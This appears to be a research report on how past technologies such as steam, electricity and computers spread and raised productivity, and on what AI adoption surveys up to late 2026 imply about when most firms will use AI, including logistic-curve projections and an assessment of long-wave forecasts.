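Comin and Mestieri's figures on intensity of use differ somewhat between the two groups, though not cleanly. The average country used telephones about a third as intensively as Western countries did, cars about a quarter as intensively, and rail freight and steel around 70% as intensively. But tractors and harvesters, which are production equipment, were spread as unevenly as telephones and cars, so a technology's purpose is only a rough guide to how it will spread.

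### Diffusion times by type of technology

There are far more individual technologies to study than the five technological revolutions, but the 265 American diffusion times are as long as about 300 years, and the range is too wide to be useful as a whole. The extra cases are useful mainly because a forecaster can pick out a smaller group that resembles the technology in question.

The diffusion times in the table come from Grubler and Nakicenovic and from Grubler's two versions of *Time for a Change*, and the adoption lags are Fink and colleagues' averages across countries. A dash means these works give no figure. Technologies that people could use on existing roads and tracks, such as cars and diesel locomotives, had the shortest diffusion times. Technologies that needed a new network, or a new fuel supply for a whole economy, took 31 to 100 years.

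| Type | Technology | Diffusion time in years (10% to 90%) | Average adoption lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport networks | Canals | 31 (US) | – |
| Transport networks | Railways | 55 (US), about 70 (several countries) | 75 to 78 |
| Transport networks | Surfaced roads | 64 (US) | – |
| Energy | Successive energy sources | about 90 (US), about 100 (world) | – |
| Energy | Electricity | – | 49 |
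| Energy | Solar power | – | 56 |
| Energy | Wind power | – | 23 |
| Industrial and transport equipment | Merchant ships | about 70 (UK) | 119 |
| Industrial and transport equipment | Steelmaking processes | under 20 to nearly 70 (US) | 14 to 66 |
| Industrial and transport equipment | Diesel and electric locomotives | about 15 (several countries) | – |
| Road vehicles | Cars in place of horses | 12 to 15 (US) | 39 |
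| Road vehicles | Catalytic converters | 12 (US) | – |
| Communications and computing | Telephones | – | 51 |
| Communications and computing | Mobile phones | – | 14 |
| Communications and computing | Personal computers | – | 14 |
| Communications and computing | Internet | – | 6 |

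## How long past technologies took to raise productivity

A technology can spread through most of an industry without speeding up the growth of output per hour. In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power in American factories, and by 1919 they supplied more than half. Yet output per hour grew slightly more slowly in those twenty years than in the 1890s, before rising by 72% over the next ten years.

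The economic historian Paul David made this case famous in a 1990 article that compared the dynamo, or electric generator, with the computer. Firms had spent heavily on computers with little visible gain, and David argued that electricity had gone through a similar delay. He restated the argument with newer figures in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000).

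### Shafts, belts and motors

Thomas Edison introduced central generating stations in 1881, and factories probably first used electricity to drive machinery in 1883. The 1889 share in the table comes from David, and everything else comes from Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), a history of how American factories switched to electricity.

| Year | Electric share of factory power | Output per hour (1879 = 100) | Yearly growth in output per hour over the previous ten years | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
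|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 0.5% | 127 | 2.4% | 78 |
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 1.4% | 70 |
| 1909 | just under 25% | 167 | 1.3% | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 1.1% | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 5.6% | 75 |

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long shaft that hung from the ceiling. Belts ran from the shaft to the machines, which had to stand in rows alongside it. The whole system turned all day even when few machines were in use, and friction took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. A broken shaft could stop every machine in the room.

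The first factories to go electric replaced the engine with a motor and kept everything else. At one Connecticut textile mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts. In the 1890s some firms moved to group drive, in which each department had its own motor and a shorter shaft. General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, used 43 motors to turn about a mile of shafting. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%, but fuel for power made up only 0.5% to 3% of production costs, so the saving was less than 1% of the total.

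The larger gains came from unit drive, which put a motor on every machine and did away with the shafts. Unit drive needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor needed enough power for its own machine's heaviest load. But it let manufacturers arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes through the space where the shafts had been, put up lighter buildings, and repair one machine while the rest kept going. At an engineering meeting in 1901, a Columbia University professor summarised reports that output had risen by 20% to 30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and workforce. The reports came from firms that had chosen to electrify early, so an average factory would probably have gained less.

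Engineers therefore knew about the benefits about twenty years before they appeared in national figures. Devine gives several reasons for the delay. Machine tools still came with pulleys for belts, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their models for unit drive. Cheap power from electric utilities arrived late. In 1909 most factory motors ran on electricity generated on site, and utilities did not supply most of it until the following decade. Few owners would scrap equipment that still worked, so the new layouts spread mainly through new buildings. A General Electric engineer was still recommending group drive for many uses in 1926, and a shoe factory in Maine kept its motor-driven line shafts until 1962.

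Nobody collected figures on how many factories used each system. Devine used engineers' debates, the design of machine tools and the growth of the utilities to infer that unit drive became the most common system only after the First World War. The timing of this step, the most important one, is therefore an informed estimate.

The figures for capital fit the account fairly well. David points out that factories using group drive added motors but kept their shafts and belts, so firms paid for more equipment without reorganising the work. Output per unit of capital fell by half between 1879 and 1919, although much of that fall came before electricity mattered. Between 1919 and 1929, factory output rose 64%, while hours worked fell 5% and capital grew only 8%.

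Electricity explains only part of the acceleration in productivity growth in the 1920s. David's 1990 article compared industries and linked about half of the acceleration to growth in the number and power of factory motors. Because this link is a correlation, electricity may not have caused even that half. Industries with booming demand put up new buildings, which had a separate motor for each machine, and some of these industries might have become more productive anyway.

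### Why the gain comes after the halfway point

Assuming electric motors would eventually have supplied all factory power, the shares in the table imply a diffusion time of about 30 years, with the halfway point just before 1920. Productivity began to surge at about the same time. David notes that we should expect this from simple algebra, because a cost-saving technology has its largest effect on productivity growth only after it passes 50% of its eventual use.

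A logistic curve shows why. Let *F* be the share of factories using the technology and *s* the saving it brings to each of them. The total saving is *F* × *s*, and it grows each year by

*F*′*s* + *F s*′

where the dashes mean yearly change. The first term is the gain from new users, who are most numerous at the halfway point. The second is the gain from improvements that reach existing users, and it continues to increase as more factories adopt. If *s* rises steadily, the two together peak after the halfway point.

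The algebra explains a delay of roughly the time a technology takes to reach half its eventual users, but not why American productivity growth stayed so flat while electricity went from 5% to 53% of factory power. Growth could have stayed that flat only if *s* was very small before unit drive, as the figures on fuel costs suggest.

### Steam in Britain

The economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated how much steam added to British productivity, using a method called growth accounting. For steam engines in mines and factories, the yearly contribution to growth in output per worker is

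*a* × *g* + *c*

where *a* is the share of national income that goes to the owners of steam engines, *g* is the growth of steam power per worker, and *c* is the yearly saving from cheaper steam power as a share of GDP. Railways get a similar calculation. The table gives the results, in percentage points a year, from Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*.

| Period | Engines in mines and factories | Railways | Total |
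|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Steam power per worker grew by about 4% a year both before 1800 and after 1870, but that growth added about twenty times as much to output per worker in the later period. A technology's effect on national productivity depends on its share of the economy as well as its growth rate, and steam engines accounted for only 0.1% of national income in the first period, compared with 2.2% in the second.

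Steam power spread slowly because it was expensive. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but a horsepower of steam in a Lancashire mill cost about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830. Until 1830, water wheels supplied as much of Britain's power as steam did. High-pressure engines cut the annual cost to £8 by 1870 and £4 by 1910.

Crafts put the delay between Watt's engine and its main effect on productivity at about 80 years. The journal version, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts 2004), dates the peak effect to about a hundred years after Watt. Both figures combine railways with the engines used in mines and factories, which raised productivity at different times. Railways were adding 0.16 percentage points to annual productivity growth within two decades of the first major line, which opened in 1830, and they account for most of the peak after 1850. The contribution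 from engines in mines and factories was still rising after 1870. If railways are treated as a separate technology, the delay is at most 40 years for them and more than a century for the steam engine.

The estimates leave out gains that steam made possible elsewhere, such as larger factories and more trade by steamship. Crafts thinks including these gains would put even more of steam's effect after 1850.

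### Computers and the Solow paradox

In 1987 the American economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The remark became known as the Solow paradox. American total factor productivity, which measures output relative to labour and capital combined, grew by about 1.4% a year from 1890 to 1966, but by only 0.04% a year from 1966 to 1989.

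David thought Solow was looking too early. Computers provided under 1% of the services that American businesses got from their equipment in 1979 and about 5% in 1985, roughly where electric motors stood in factories in 1899. Firms also used computers much as earlier firms had used group drive. Many kept their mainframes and used new personal computers as terminals for them. Staff could produce better-looking letters and reports, but firms hardly changed how they organised the work.

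Growth in output per hour in American business rose from 1.5% a year in 1991–1995 to 2.4% a year in 1996–2001. In the growth accounts that Crafts reproduces, the contribution of computers, software and telecoms equipment rose from 0.87 to 1.79 percentage points a year, enough to account for the whole acceleration. This acceleration came about 25 years after the microprocessor appeared in 1971.

Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, questions whether there was any paradox to explain. In growth accounting estimates, computing already contributed 0.68 percentage points a year between 1974 and 1990, which was half of all growth in output per hour and well above steam's contribution in its best period. Part of the difference between computing and steam comes from how American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, but Crafts estimates that this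 adds only about 0.2 points. On this view, the statistics did include computing's contribution, but slow growth from other sources obscured it.

David identified when productivity growth visibly accelerated, while Crafts calculated how much of the growth came from one technology, whatever else was happening. For computers, David's method gives a delay of 25 years and Crafts's gives hardly any. Anyone forecasting that AI will raise productivity by a certain date needs to specify which measure they are using.

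The revival lasted only until about 2005. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) distinguish inventions like the light bulb, which raise productivity growth only while they are spreading, from general-purpose technologies, which have longer-lasting effects because they lead to further inventions. Economists usually classify computing as a general-purpose technology, but ten years of faster growth is closer to what one would expect from an invention like the light bulb.

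### The productivity J-curve

Part of the delay may come from how statisticians measure productivity. Firms that adopt a new technology spend a lot on training staff and redesigning procedures. This spending is an investment, because it pays off later, but national accounts mostly do not record it as one. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) argues that measured productivity therefore dips at first and rises later, in a J-shaped curve.

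Suppose a company has 100 workers who each produce $100,000 of goods a year. The company takes ten of them off production for three years to redesign the work around a new computer system. The ten then return to their old jobs, and all 100 workers produce 6% more than before.

| Year | Workers producing goods | Workers redesigning | Goods produced | Measured output per worker | Output per worker, counting the redesign |
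|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | $10.0m | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 1 to 3 | 90 | 10 | $9.0m | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| 4 onwards | 100 | 0 | $10.6m | $106,000 | $106,000 |

The last column includes the redesign as output worth $1 million a year, the value of the goods the ten workers would otherwise have produced. Measured productivity falls by 10% and then jumps by almost 18%, although the true change is a single rise of 6%. Part of that 6% is a return on the $3 million the company invested in the redesign. Official figures for total factor productivity would count the whole 6% as greater efficiency, because they leave the $3 million out of capital. Statistics therefore understate productivity growth early on and overstate it later.

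The dip would be much shallower across a whole economy, because firms reorganise at different times. If a tenth of firms were reorganising in any one year, measured output per worker would be 1% too low.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated that American total factor productivity was 11.3% above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. Because the gap had widened, official figures were still understating productivity growth more than forty years after the first microprocessor. The effect of AI was small in 2017 but growing.

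By these figures, the J-curve explains less than a third of the slowdown in American productivity growth. A gap that widens from 11.3% to 15.9% in 13 years adds about 0.3 points a year to growth, but growth fell by more than a point after about 2005. The correction also raises growth before 2005, so it explains even less than 0.3 points of the slowdown.

The J-curve is also hard to test while it is happening, because a company whose reorganisation will pay off in five years and one that is wasting its money both show high spending and disappointing output. Brynjolfsson and colleagues addressed this by inferring firms' hidden capital from their stock-market values. But share prices also reflect monopoly profits and investors' enthusiasm, which both tend to be high when a new technology is fashionable.

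### Whether the delay is a general law

David's evidence comes from factories in one country. If a general-purpose technology always raises productivity after a long reorganisation, electricity should have had a similar effect in other industrial economies. Ristuccia and Solomou tested this with new data on electricity in manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan in *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?*. They found no general boost to productivity from its spread, and therefore question whether the theory of general-purpose technologies is useful for understanding technology and long-term growth.

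A supporter of David could reply that the countries reorganised their factories to different degrees. David himself held that the gains depend on decisions by firms and governments and are not guaranteed. This may be correct, but it would mean that there is no standard delay. A forecaster would need to know how well a particular country would reorganise, which cannot be predicted from the history of American factories.

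The economic historian Alexander Field doubts that economic history needs the concept of a general-purpose technology. He argues that American technology advanced even faster in the 1930s than in the 1920s, and that the advances came from many sources, including industrial research, road transport and distribution. If many technologies raised productivity together, the forty years between Edison's power stations and the 1920s don't measure how long any one of them took to do so.

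The three standard cases also had different causes. An article in the magazine of the International Monetary Fund, IMF (2025), presents them as versions of one process, in which steam moved workers into factories, electricity changed production lines and computers changed administration. But Devine found that American manufacturers switched from water to steam without much change to their buildings or machines. Crafts's figures likewise suggest that British firms were waiting for cheaper engines, more than for a better way to organise a mill. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb observe that economists have concentrated on what general-purpose technologies have in common, although each brings a distinct benefit. If the bottleneck was the price of engines in one case and the layout of factories in another, the length of either delay is a poor guide to a technology with a different bottleneck. (Some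 people argue that AI could do much of its own reorganising.)

### Whether the delays have shortened

Measured from the usual starting dates, steam took about 80 to 100 years to raise productivity, electricity about 40 and computers about 25. Other reasonable dates give different delays.

| Technology | Usual starting date | Delay | Another starting date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam (Britain) | Watt's patent, 1769 | 80 to 100 years | First major railway, 1830 | 20 to 40 years |
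| Electricity (US factories) | Central power stations, 1881 | about 40 years | Most engineers expect unit drive to win for large machines, 1904 | about 15 years |
| Computers (US) | Microprocessor, 1971 | about 25 years | First commercial computers, about 1951 | about 45 years |

With the usual dates, each delay is at most about two-thirds as long as the one before. If that pattern continued, the next technology would have a delay of around 15 years. With the other dates, there is no downward trend, and computers have the longest delay of the three.

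Even the usual dates are weak evidence that delays are getting shorter, because three unrelated numbers would be in descending order one time in six. If the delays are independent and follow no trend, the next one has only a 50% chance of falling between the shortest and longest so far, 25 and 100 years. The lag of 20 to 30 years between innovation and growth is not a fourth case, because it came from a simulated economy.

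Adoption lags have clearly shortened over the past two centuries, but productivity delays may not have, because a country can import a computer faster than its companies can change how they work. David compared how quickly firms took up electric motors and computers and found almost identical rates. Motors driving individual machines or groups of machines increased their share of factory power by 26.2% a year from 1899 to 1914, and computers increased their share of equipment services by 26.4% a year from 1979 to 1997. The match is less impressive than it looks, because the computer figure includes improvements in quality, the motor figure does not, and David had to extrapolate the computer series after 1992. David thought such matches were probably coincidences and warned against using the path of electricity to predict that of computing.

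Later events support the warning. In 2000 David suggested that hand-held devices, working from home and networks linking companies could speed up productivity growth in older industries. Over the next fifteen years the devices and networks became commonplace, but American productivity growth slowed.

This list also omits technologies that failed, because economists can measure a productivity delay only once productivity has risen. The three delays therefore cannot show how long to wait before concluding that a technology has failed.

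In 1919, electric motors supplied half of factory power, but productivity growth was at its lowest for forty years, so the electric share of power would have misled a forecaster. The number of factories that had rebuilt production around unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor, would have been a much better indicator, but nobody collected that figure.

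## How fast AI has spread so far

Surveys of AI leave a similar gap. They provide rough estimates of how many people and firms use it, but much less information about how many have reorganised their work around it. Even the estimates of use depend on whom researchers ask and what they count as use.

A Federal Reserve staff note (2026), which TechInformed summarised, compares three American surveys of AI adoption at the end of 2025. The Census Bureau found that 18% of firms used AI. A survey of workers found that 41% used generative AI (which produces text, images or sound on request) for their jobs. A survey of executives implied that 78% of the labour force worked for firms that had adopted AI.

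Company size explains part of the gap, because large firms employ more people and are more likely to use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, found that the 18% of firms using AI accounted for 32% of employment. Federal Reserve staff attributed the rest to the wording of the questions, how much use people thought worth mentioning, how much each respondent knew, and perhaps a wish to give the answer that sounds good.

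### What the newest figures count

A quarter of American businesses now use AI, according to Census Bureau figures reported by *Fortune* in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the Bureau's survey with two sources that give much higher figures. Ramp, which runs a spending platform for companies, checks which of its customers paid for an AI product that month. The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries about their organisations, and more than a third of them worked for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue.

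Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* page reports how often American employees use AI. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming run a separate tracker of generative AI, which also estimates hours of use. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI at work* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports the tracker's results for May.

| What counts | Share | Date in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
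| Organisations regularly using AI in at least one function (97 countries) | nearly 90% | May to June | Benaich |
| Ramp's US customers paying for AI that month | 55.9% | September | Benaich |
| US businesses using AI in any function in the past two weeks | 25% | December | *Fortune* |
| US employees using AI at work a few times a year or more | 53% | August | Gallup |
| US employees using AI at work a few times a week or more | 32% | August | Gallup |
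| US employees using AI at work daily | 16% | August | Gallup |
| US workers using generative AI for their jobs | 45.2% | May | Nordqvist |
| US work hours in which people use generative AI | 6.3% | May | Nordqvist |
| US work hours that generative AI saves | 2.2% | May | Nordqvist |

The Census survey represents American business best, but its wording keeps changing. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked only whether firms used AI to produce goods or services, and then it began asking about use in any business function. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) shows that among firms with at least 250 employees, the share answering yes rose from about 12% in September 2025 to about 30% by February 2026. Much of that jump probably came from the broader question. By early October the share was 40.7%, compared with 21% to 24% among firms with fewer than 50 employees.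 Since 19 October, because of an executive order, the Bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence", with a note that this used to be called AI. The December figure may therefore reflect a second change of wording.

Daily use of AI at work is growing faster than overall use. A year earlier, Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* reported that 45% of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 10% used it daily. Daily use has since risen by more than half, and overall use by less than a fifth. However, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* notes that a survey by Hartley and colleagues found a decrease in use at work.

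*Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compares workers and firms in the United States with those in Europe. In early 2026, 43% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, against an average of 32% in Germany, France, Italy, Sweden, the Netherlands and the UK, according to Nielsen's *AI Use in the Real World*. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the UK, Germany and Australia. 69% of firms used AI, but the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years.

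Other surveys also find widespread use and limited change. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57% of American firms using AI use it in three or fewer business functions. In McKinsey's survey, 37% of respondents credited AI with some positive effect on operating profit, and that share was flat in 2026. Gallup found that 65% of employees at organisations with AI thought it had helped their productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users surveyed by Gallup mostly reported spending less time searching and writing, and most saw no change in how much they collaborated.

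### AI compared with computers and the internet

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) makes the most careful comparison with earlier technologies. In 1984 a large government survey began asking Americans whether they used a computer for their jobs. Bick and colleagues asked about generative AI in nearly the same words and weighted their online sample to match the working-age population.

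Years are counted here from each technology's first mass-market product, taken to be the IBM PC in 1981, the opening of the internet to commercial traffic in 1995, and ChatGPT in November 2022. About 20% of people used computers in year three and 70% in year 22. Internet use rose from 20% in year two to 60% in year seven. After two years, 39% used generative AI.

Most of AI's lead over the computer came from use outside work, where 34% used generative AI after two years but only 5% had used a computer after three. At work the two were nearly level, at 27% and 25%. Bick and colleagues suggest cost as a likely reason, since a home computer was expensive, whereas anyone with a phone can use a chatbot for free.

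The 2026 version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* raises the estimate of overall use in late 2024 to 45%, and now concludes that AI spread faster than the PC at work too. By the second quarter of 2026, 61.8% of working-age adults used generative AI, according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*. Generative AI reached that level in three and a half years, while the internet took seven.

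These results depend on the starting dates, which Bick and colleagues chose partly by asking ChatGPT. They acknowledge that three popular home computers went on sale in 1977, and counting from that year would make computers appear to have spread more slowly. Others might date AI from 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest and set off the boom in deep learning, or from 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College gave the field its name.

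The table shows the number of years from several possible starting dates until about 60% of Americans used each technology. The 1999 date for computers is an estimate that assumes steady growth between Bick and colleagues' figures for years 3 and 22.

| Starting point | Generative AI | Internet | Computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mass-market product | 3.5 (ChatGPT, 2022) | 7 (commercial traffic, 1995) | 18 (IBM PC, 1981) |
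| Technical breakthrough | 14 (AlexNet, 2012) | 19 (internet protocols, 1983) | 28 (microprocessor, 1971) |
| Early origins | 70 (Dartmouth workshop, 1956) | 33 (ARPANET, 1969) | 48 (first commercial computers, about 1951) |

AI is the fastest of the three in the top two rows and the slowest in the bottom one. Counting AI from 2012 but the other two from their first mass-market products puts AI between the internet and the computer. Counting AI from 1956 makes it the slowest, whichever start dates are used for the other two.

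An early start date also doesn't fit the table, which counts only users of generative AI. Someone who dates AI from 1956 should also count people who used it without knowing, for instance through spam filters and search engines. Most Americans online were doing that well before 2022, so 70 years would greatly overstate how long AI took to spread. Product launches are the fairest start dates for a survey of people who knowingly use a product, but they leave out the decades of research that made each product possible.

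The ranking could also change if researchers counted hours of use instead of users. In May 2026, 45.2% of workers used generative AI, but AI use took up only 6.3% of all workers' hours. The average user therefore spent about 14% of the working week on it, or five and a half hours out of forty. Nobody asked about hours in 1984, when 25% of workers used a computer. But if those workers spent more than a quarter of their time on it, or ten hours a week, computers took up a larger share of work hours than AI did at a similar age. That much use seems quite likely, since many of them were secretaries and other office staff.

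### Whether the spread of AI is unusual

Lee Vinsel, a scholar of technology and society, thinks people have adopted AI in an ordinary way. His talk to historians, *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (Vinsel, 2026), drew on decades of sociology to describe how people usually take up new tools. Information spreads, a few enthusiasts show what a tool can do, and others try it and keep it if it helps. Hype encourages people to experiment, but they trust their own experience more. Most wait until a tool is clearly useful and easy to use. When managers impose a tool on their staff, Vinsel treats the managers as the adopters.

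Some of the survey evidence fits this account. Gallup found that in organisations that have AI, employees who strongly agree that their manager supports its use are 1.7 times as likely as others to use it at least a few times a week, though managers may be keener on AI in jobs where it is more useful. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* suggests that the reasons some workers adopt AI and others don't may matter as much as what the technology can do.

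The research group Epoch AI argues that AI is spreading faster than almost any earlier technology. Its *After the ChatGPT Moment* fitted a trend to records of household goods such as telephones and microwaves. In that trend, the time a product took to reach 70% of American households fell from about 40 years in 1900 to about 17 in 2000. Extended to 2022, such trends predict that a new product would reach 10% of households in about 8 years and 30% in about 10.5. Epoch AI estimates that ChatGPT took just under two years to reach weekly use by 10% of Americans, and about six more months to reach 30%.

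The comparison is rough because Epoch AI kept only products that eventually reached 70% of households, and it compared households with individuals. Still, the gap between 8 years and 2 years is too big for these problems to explain easily.

Vinsel and Epoch AI disagree less than they seem to. Vinsel describes how people decide to adopt a technology, and that process could be ordinary but still quick if the product is free to try. The claim that most people are slow to adopt is harder to reconcile with a product that about 45% of adults were using within two years, but it fits regular use better. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, nearly 90% of people who use generative AI do so every week, but only a quarter do so every day, so daily users make up about 15% of adults.

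### How falling costs affect the spread

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of a given level of performance has been falling about 13-fold a year on average. In one example, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell much faster, dropping 750-fold from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later.

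Cheaper technology normally spreads faster and further, because it becomes worthwhile for more users. Steam power spread through British mills mainly after 1830, as its price fell by 60% over forty years. At the rate Epoch AI reports, the price of AI falls by 92% a year.

But the price of AI is often a small part of the cost of using it. Suppose a law firm spends $1 on AI to summarise a long document and $9 of a lawyer's time to check the summary. A 13-fold fall in the price of AI cuts the total from $10 to $9.08, which is unlikely to persuade many firms that had decided against using AI. If a software company instead spends $90 on AI agents that write and test a program and $10 on supervising them, the same fall cuts the total from $100 to about $17.

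Falling prices should matter most where AI works for long periods with little supervision. They matter least to people who already use a free chatbot, and they don't directly reduce the cost of retraining staff or redesigning a process. Early electric motors had a similar limitation, since they saved little except fuel.

Users may also spend their savings on better AI. Epoch AI found that when the AI company Anthropic released a new model, nearly all paid use of its models through one popular service moved to it within two months. Companies that always want the newest model will not see their bills fall 13-fold, although they will get better AI for their money.

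### When most firms might use AI

A forecaster can combine the Census figure with the diffusion times of past technologies. If every firm eventually uses AI and the share of firms using it follows a logistic curve, the ratio of users to non-users grows by a factor of 81 (3⁴) over one diffusion time. Going from 25% to 90% raises the ratio from 1/3 to 9, a factor of 27 (3³), so it takes three-quarters of the diffusion time.

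If only half of firms will ever use AI, then 25% is already the halfway point. The ratio of current users to firms that will adopt later is then 1, and it only has to rise to 9, a factor of 3², for the spread to be 90% complete. That takes half the diffusion time, and 45% of firms would then be using AI.

| Diffusion time | Similar past case | 90% of firms, if all will use AI | 45% of firms, if half will use AI |
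|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years | Cars replacing horses | 2038 | 2034 |
| 30 years | Electric motors in US factories | 2049 | 2042 |
| 50 years | Railways (55 years) | 2064 | 2052 |

Changing the diffusion time moves the date in the third column by up to 26 years, and halving the ceiling makes it 4 to 12 years earlier. A forecaster unsure of both the diffusion time and the ceiling could defend any year from 2034 to 2064.

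AI use has recently spread faster than any of the three diffusion times implies. The share of firms using AI rose from 18% around the start of 2026 to 25% by December. To reach 25% by then, a fifty-year curve would have started the year at more than 23%, and a fifteen-year curve at about 20%. The actual rise implies a diffusion time of about ten years, with 90% of firms using AI in 2034. If use levels off at half of firms, the same rise implies a diffusion time of about seven years, with 45% of firms using AI in 2030.

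One year is a short period to extrapolate from, especially since the Bureau changed its question during that year and the 25% figure is rounded. Growth could also slow, because the firms that find AI easiest to use probably adopt it first. But anyone who applies the thirty-year or fifty-year figure to this measure has to assume that growth will soon slow a lot.

Ramp's payment data suggest an even faster spread. In 2025, when the estimated share of businesses paying for AI was nearly 40%, Epoch AI fitted an S-curve to the data and projected that the share would reach about 80% by 2028. That corresponds to a diffusion time of roughly six to nine years. The figure of 55.9% for September 2026 is close to the projected path, but the numbers may not be fully comparable because Epoch AI adjusted Ramp's data to better represent American businesses in general.

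Firms' own plans are useful for predicting AI adoption only in the near future. According to TechInformed's report on government research, just over 20% of businesses in late 2025 expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% did. In 2023, businesses expected the share using AI to grow by over a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%.

### Why early figures cannot settle the ceiling

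More data will not quickly show which ceiling is right. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, which gives the tracker's quarterly results, shows that the share of workers using generative AI for their jobs rose from 33.3% in the third quarter of 2024 to 45.2% in the second quarter of 2026. Logistic curves with ceilings of 60% and 100% can both pass through these two figures.

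The curve with a 100% ceiling has a diffusion time of about 15 years, with 90% of workers using generative AI by about 2035. The curve with a 60% ceiling has a diffusion time of under nine years and reaches 90% of its ceiling, or 54% of workers, in 2028.

Yet between those two quarters the curves stay within about 0.6 percentage points of each other, while some survey results from that period fall about four points below both. The curves don't differ by more than four points until 2028, and by then, on the lower curve, AI would have nearly finished spreading.

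The ceiling on adoption appears in the data only once growth slows, and growth can slow for other reasons, such as a recession. The ceiling can also rise if AI gets better or cheaper and becomes useful to more firms, as cars became useful to more people after they had replaced horses. If software companies build AI into accounting and email programs, nearly every firm may eventually use it, though some may not realise this and would tell the Census Bureau that they don't.

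### Using AI and the spread of transformative AI

The projected dates are for firms reporting any use of AI, however minor. A shop whose owner asked a chatbot to write one advertisement in the past two weeks counts the same as a bank that has rebuilt its customer service around AI. The share of firms reporting AI use could therefore reach 90% without any change on the scale of the industrial revolution.

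The technology that surveys measure is also changing. In 2023 most people who used generative AI typed questions into a chatbot. By 2026 some firms had agents that complete long tasks on their own. A survey that counts both as "AI" records no change when a firm moves from chatbots to agents, although the move may affect the firm's output far more than its first use of a chatbot did. If transformative AI requires systems that do not exist yet, its adoption has not started, and the 25% of firms that use AI today do not count toward it.

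Transformation could also come before most firms adopt AI, if a few very large companies change the economy by using it heavily while millions of small ones hardly use it. Transformative AI could therefore arrive before or after the date when 90% of firms use AI.

The share of work hours spent using AI is a better measure of its spread than the share of firms using it. If AI use eventually reaches all work hours, the same diffusion times of 15, 30 and 50 years put it in 90% of them by about 2043, 2060 and 2082, 5 to 18 years later than for firms. But this measure will become less reliable as agents improve. When an agent does a job overnight that used to take an employee a week, nobody spends those hours using AI, so a survey of workers would miss most of the change.

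## What long-wave theorists predicted, for computing and for AI

Long-wave theorists have published forecasts for a century, and several are now old enough to check. A good record would give forecasters more reason to apply a fifty-year cycle to AI.

Devezas (2012), in *The Recent Global Crisis under the Light of the Long Wave Theory*, cites two successful long-wave forecasts. In 1922 Kondratiev wrote that the world economy was probably entering the downward phase of a long cycle, when crises would be sharper and slumps longer. The Great Depression began seven years later. In 1974 an American firm, Media General Financial Services, published a chart of long waves that pointed to a coming decline, and world growth was slower in the 1980s.

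Kondratiev's forecast was bold and mostly right, although a long American boom came before the slump. The 1974 chart is less impressive, because oil prices had already soared and the United States was already in recession. Devezas also leaves out the misses, and a list of successes chosen afterwards cannot show how often the method works. By Rostow's dates, for example, an upswing began in 1972. Prices did rise, but anyone who expected growth to rise too would have been badly wrong.

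### Opposite forecasts for the 2010s

Devezas made a forecast of his own, using data up to 2008. He smoothed world growth since 1947 with an 11-year average and fitted the curve

*P*(*t*) = 4 + 1.03 sin(2π*t*/50.14) + 0.03 sin²(2π*t*/50.14)

in which growth swings about one percentage point either side of 4% a year, over a period of 50 years. The data cover only a little more than one full swing. Extended forward, the curve peaks shortly before 2020, so Devezas expected the decade after the financial crisis to be one of worldwide expansion.

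World output did expand as forecast, but it does so in nearly every year, so a harder test is whether growth was above average. With a peak in 2019, the curve would give growth of about 4.7% a year for 2010 to 2015. Actual growth averaged 3.8%, according to figures that Akaev and Korotayev reproduce, and had fallen to 3.1% by 2015. Ignoring the wave and using the curve's long-run average of 4% would have given a much closer forecast.

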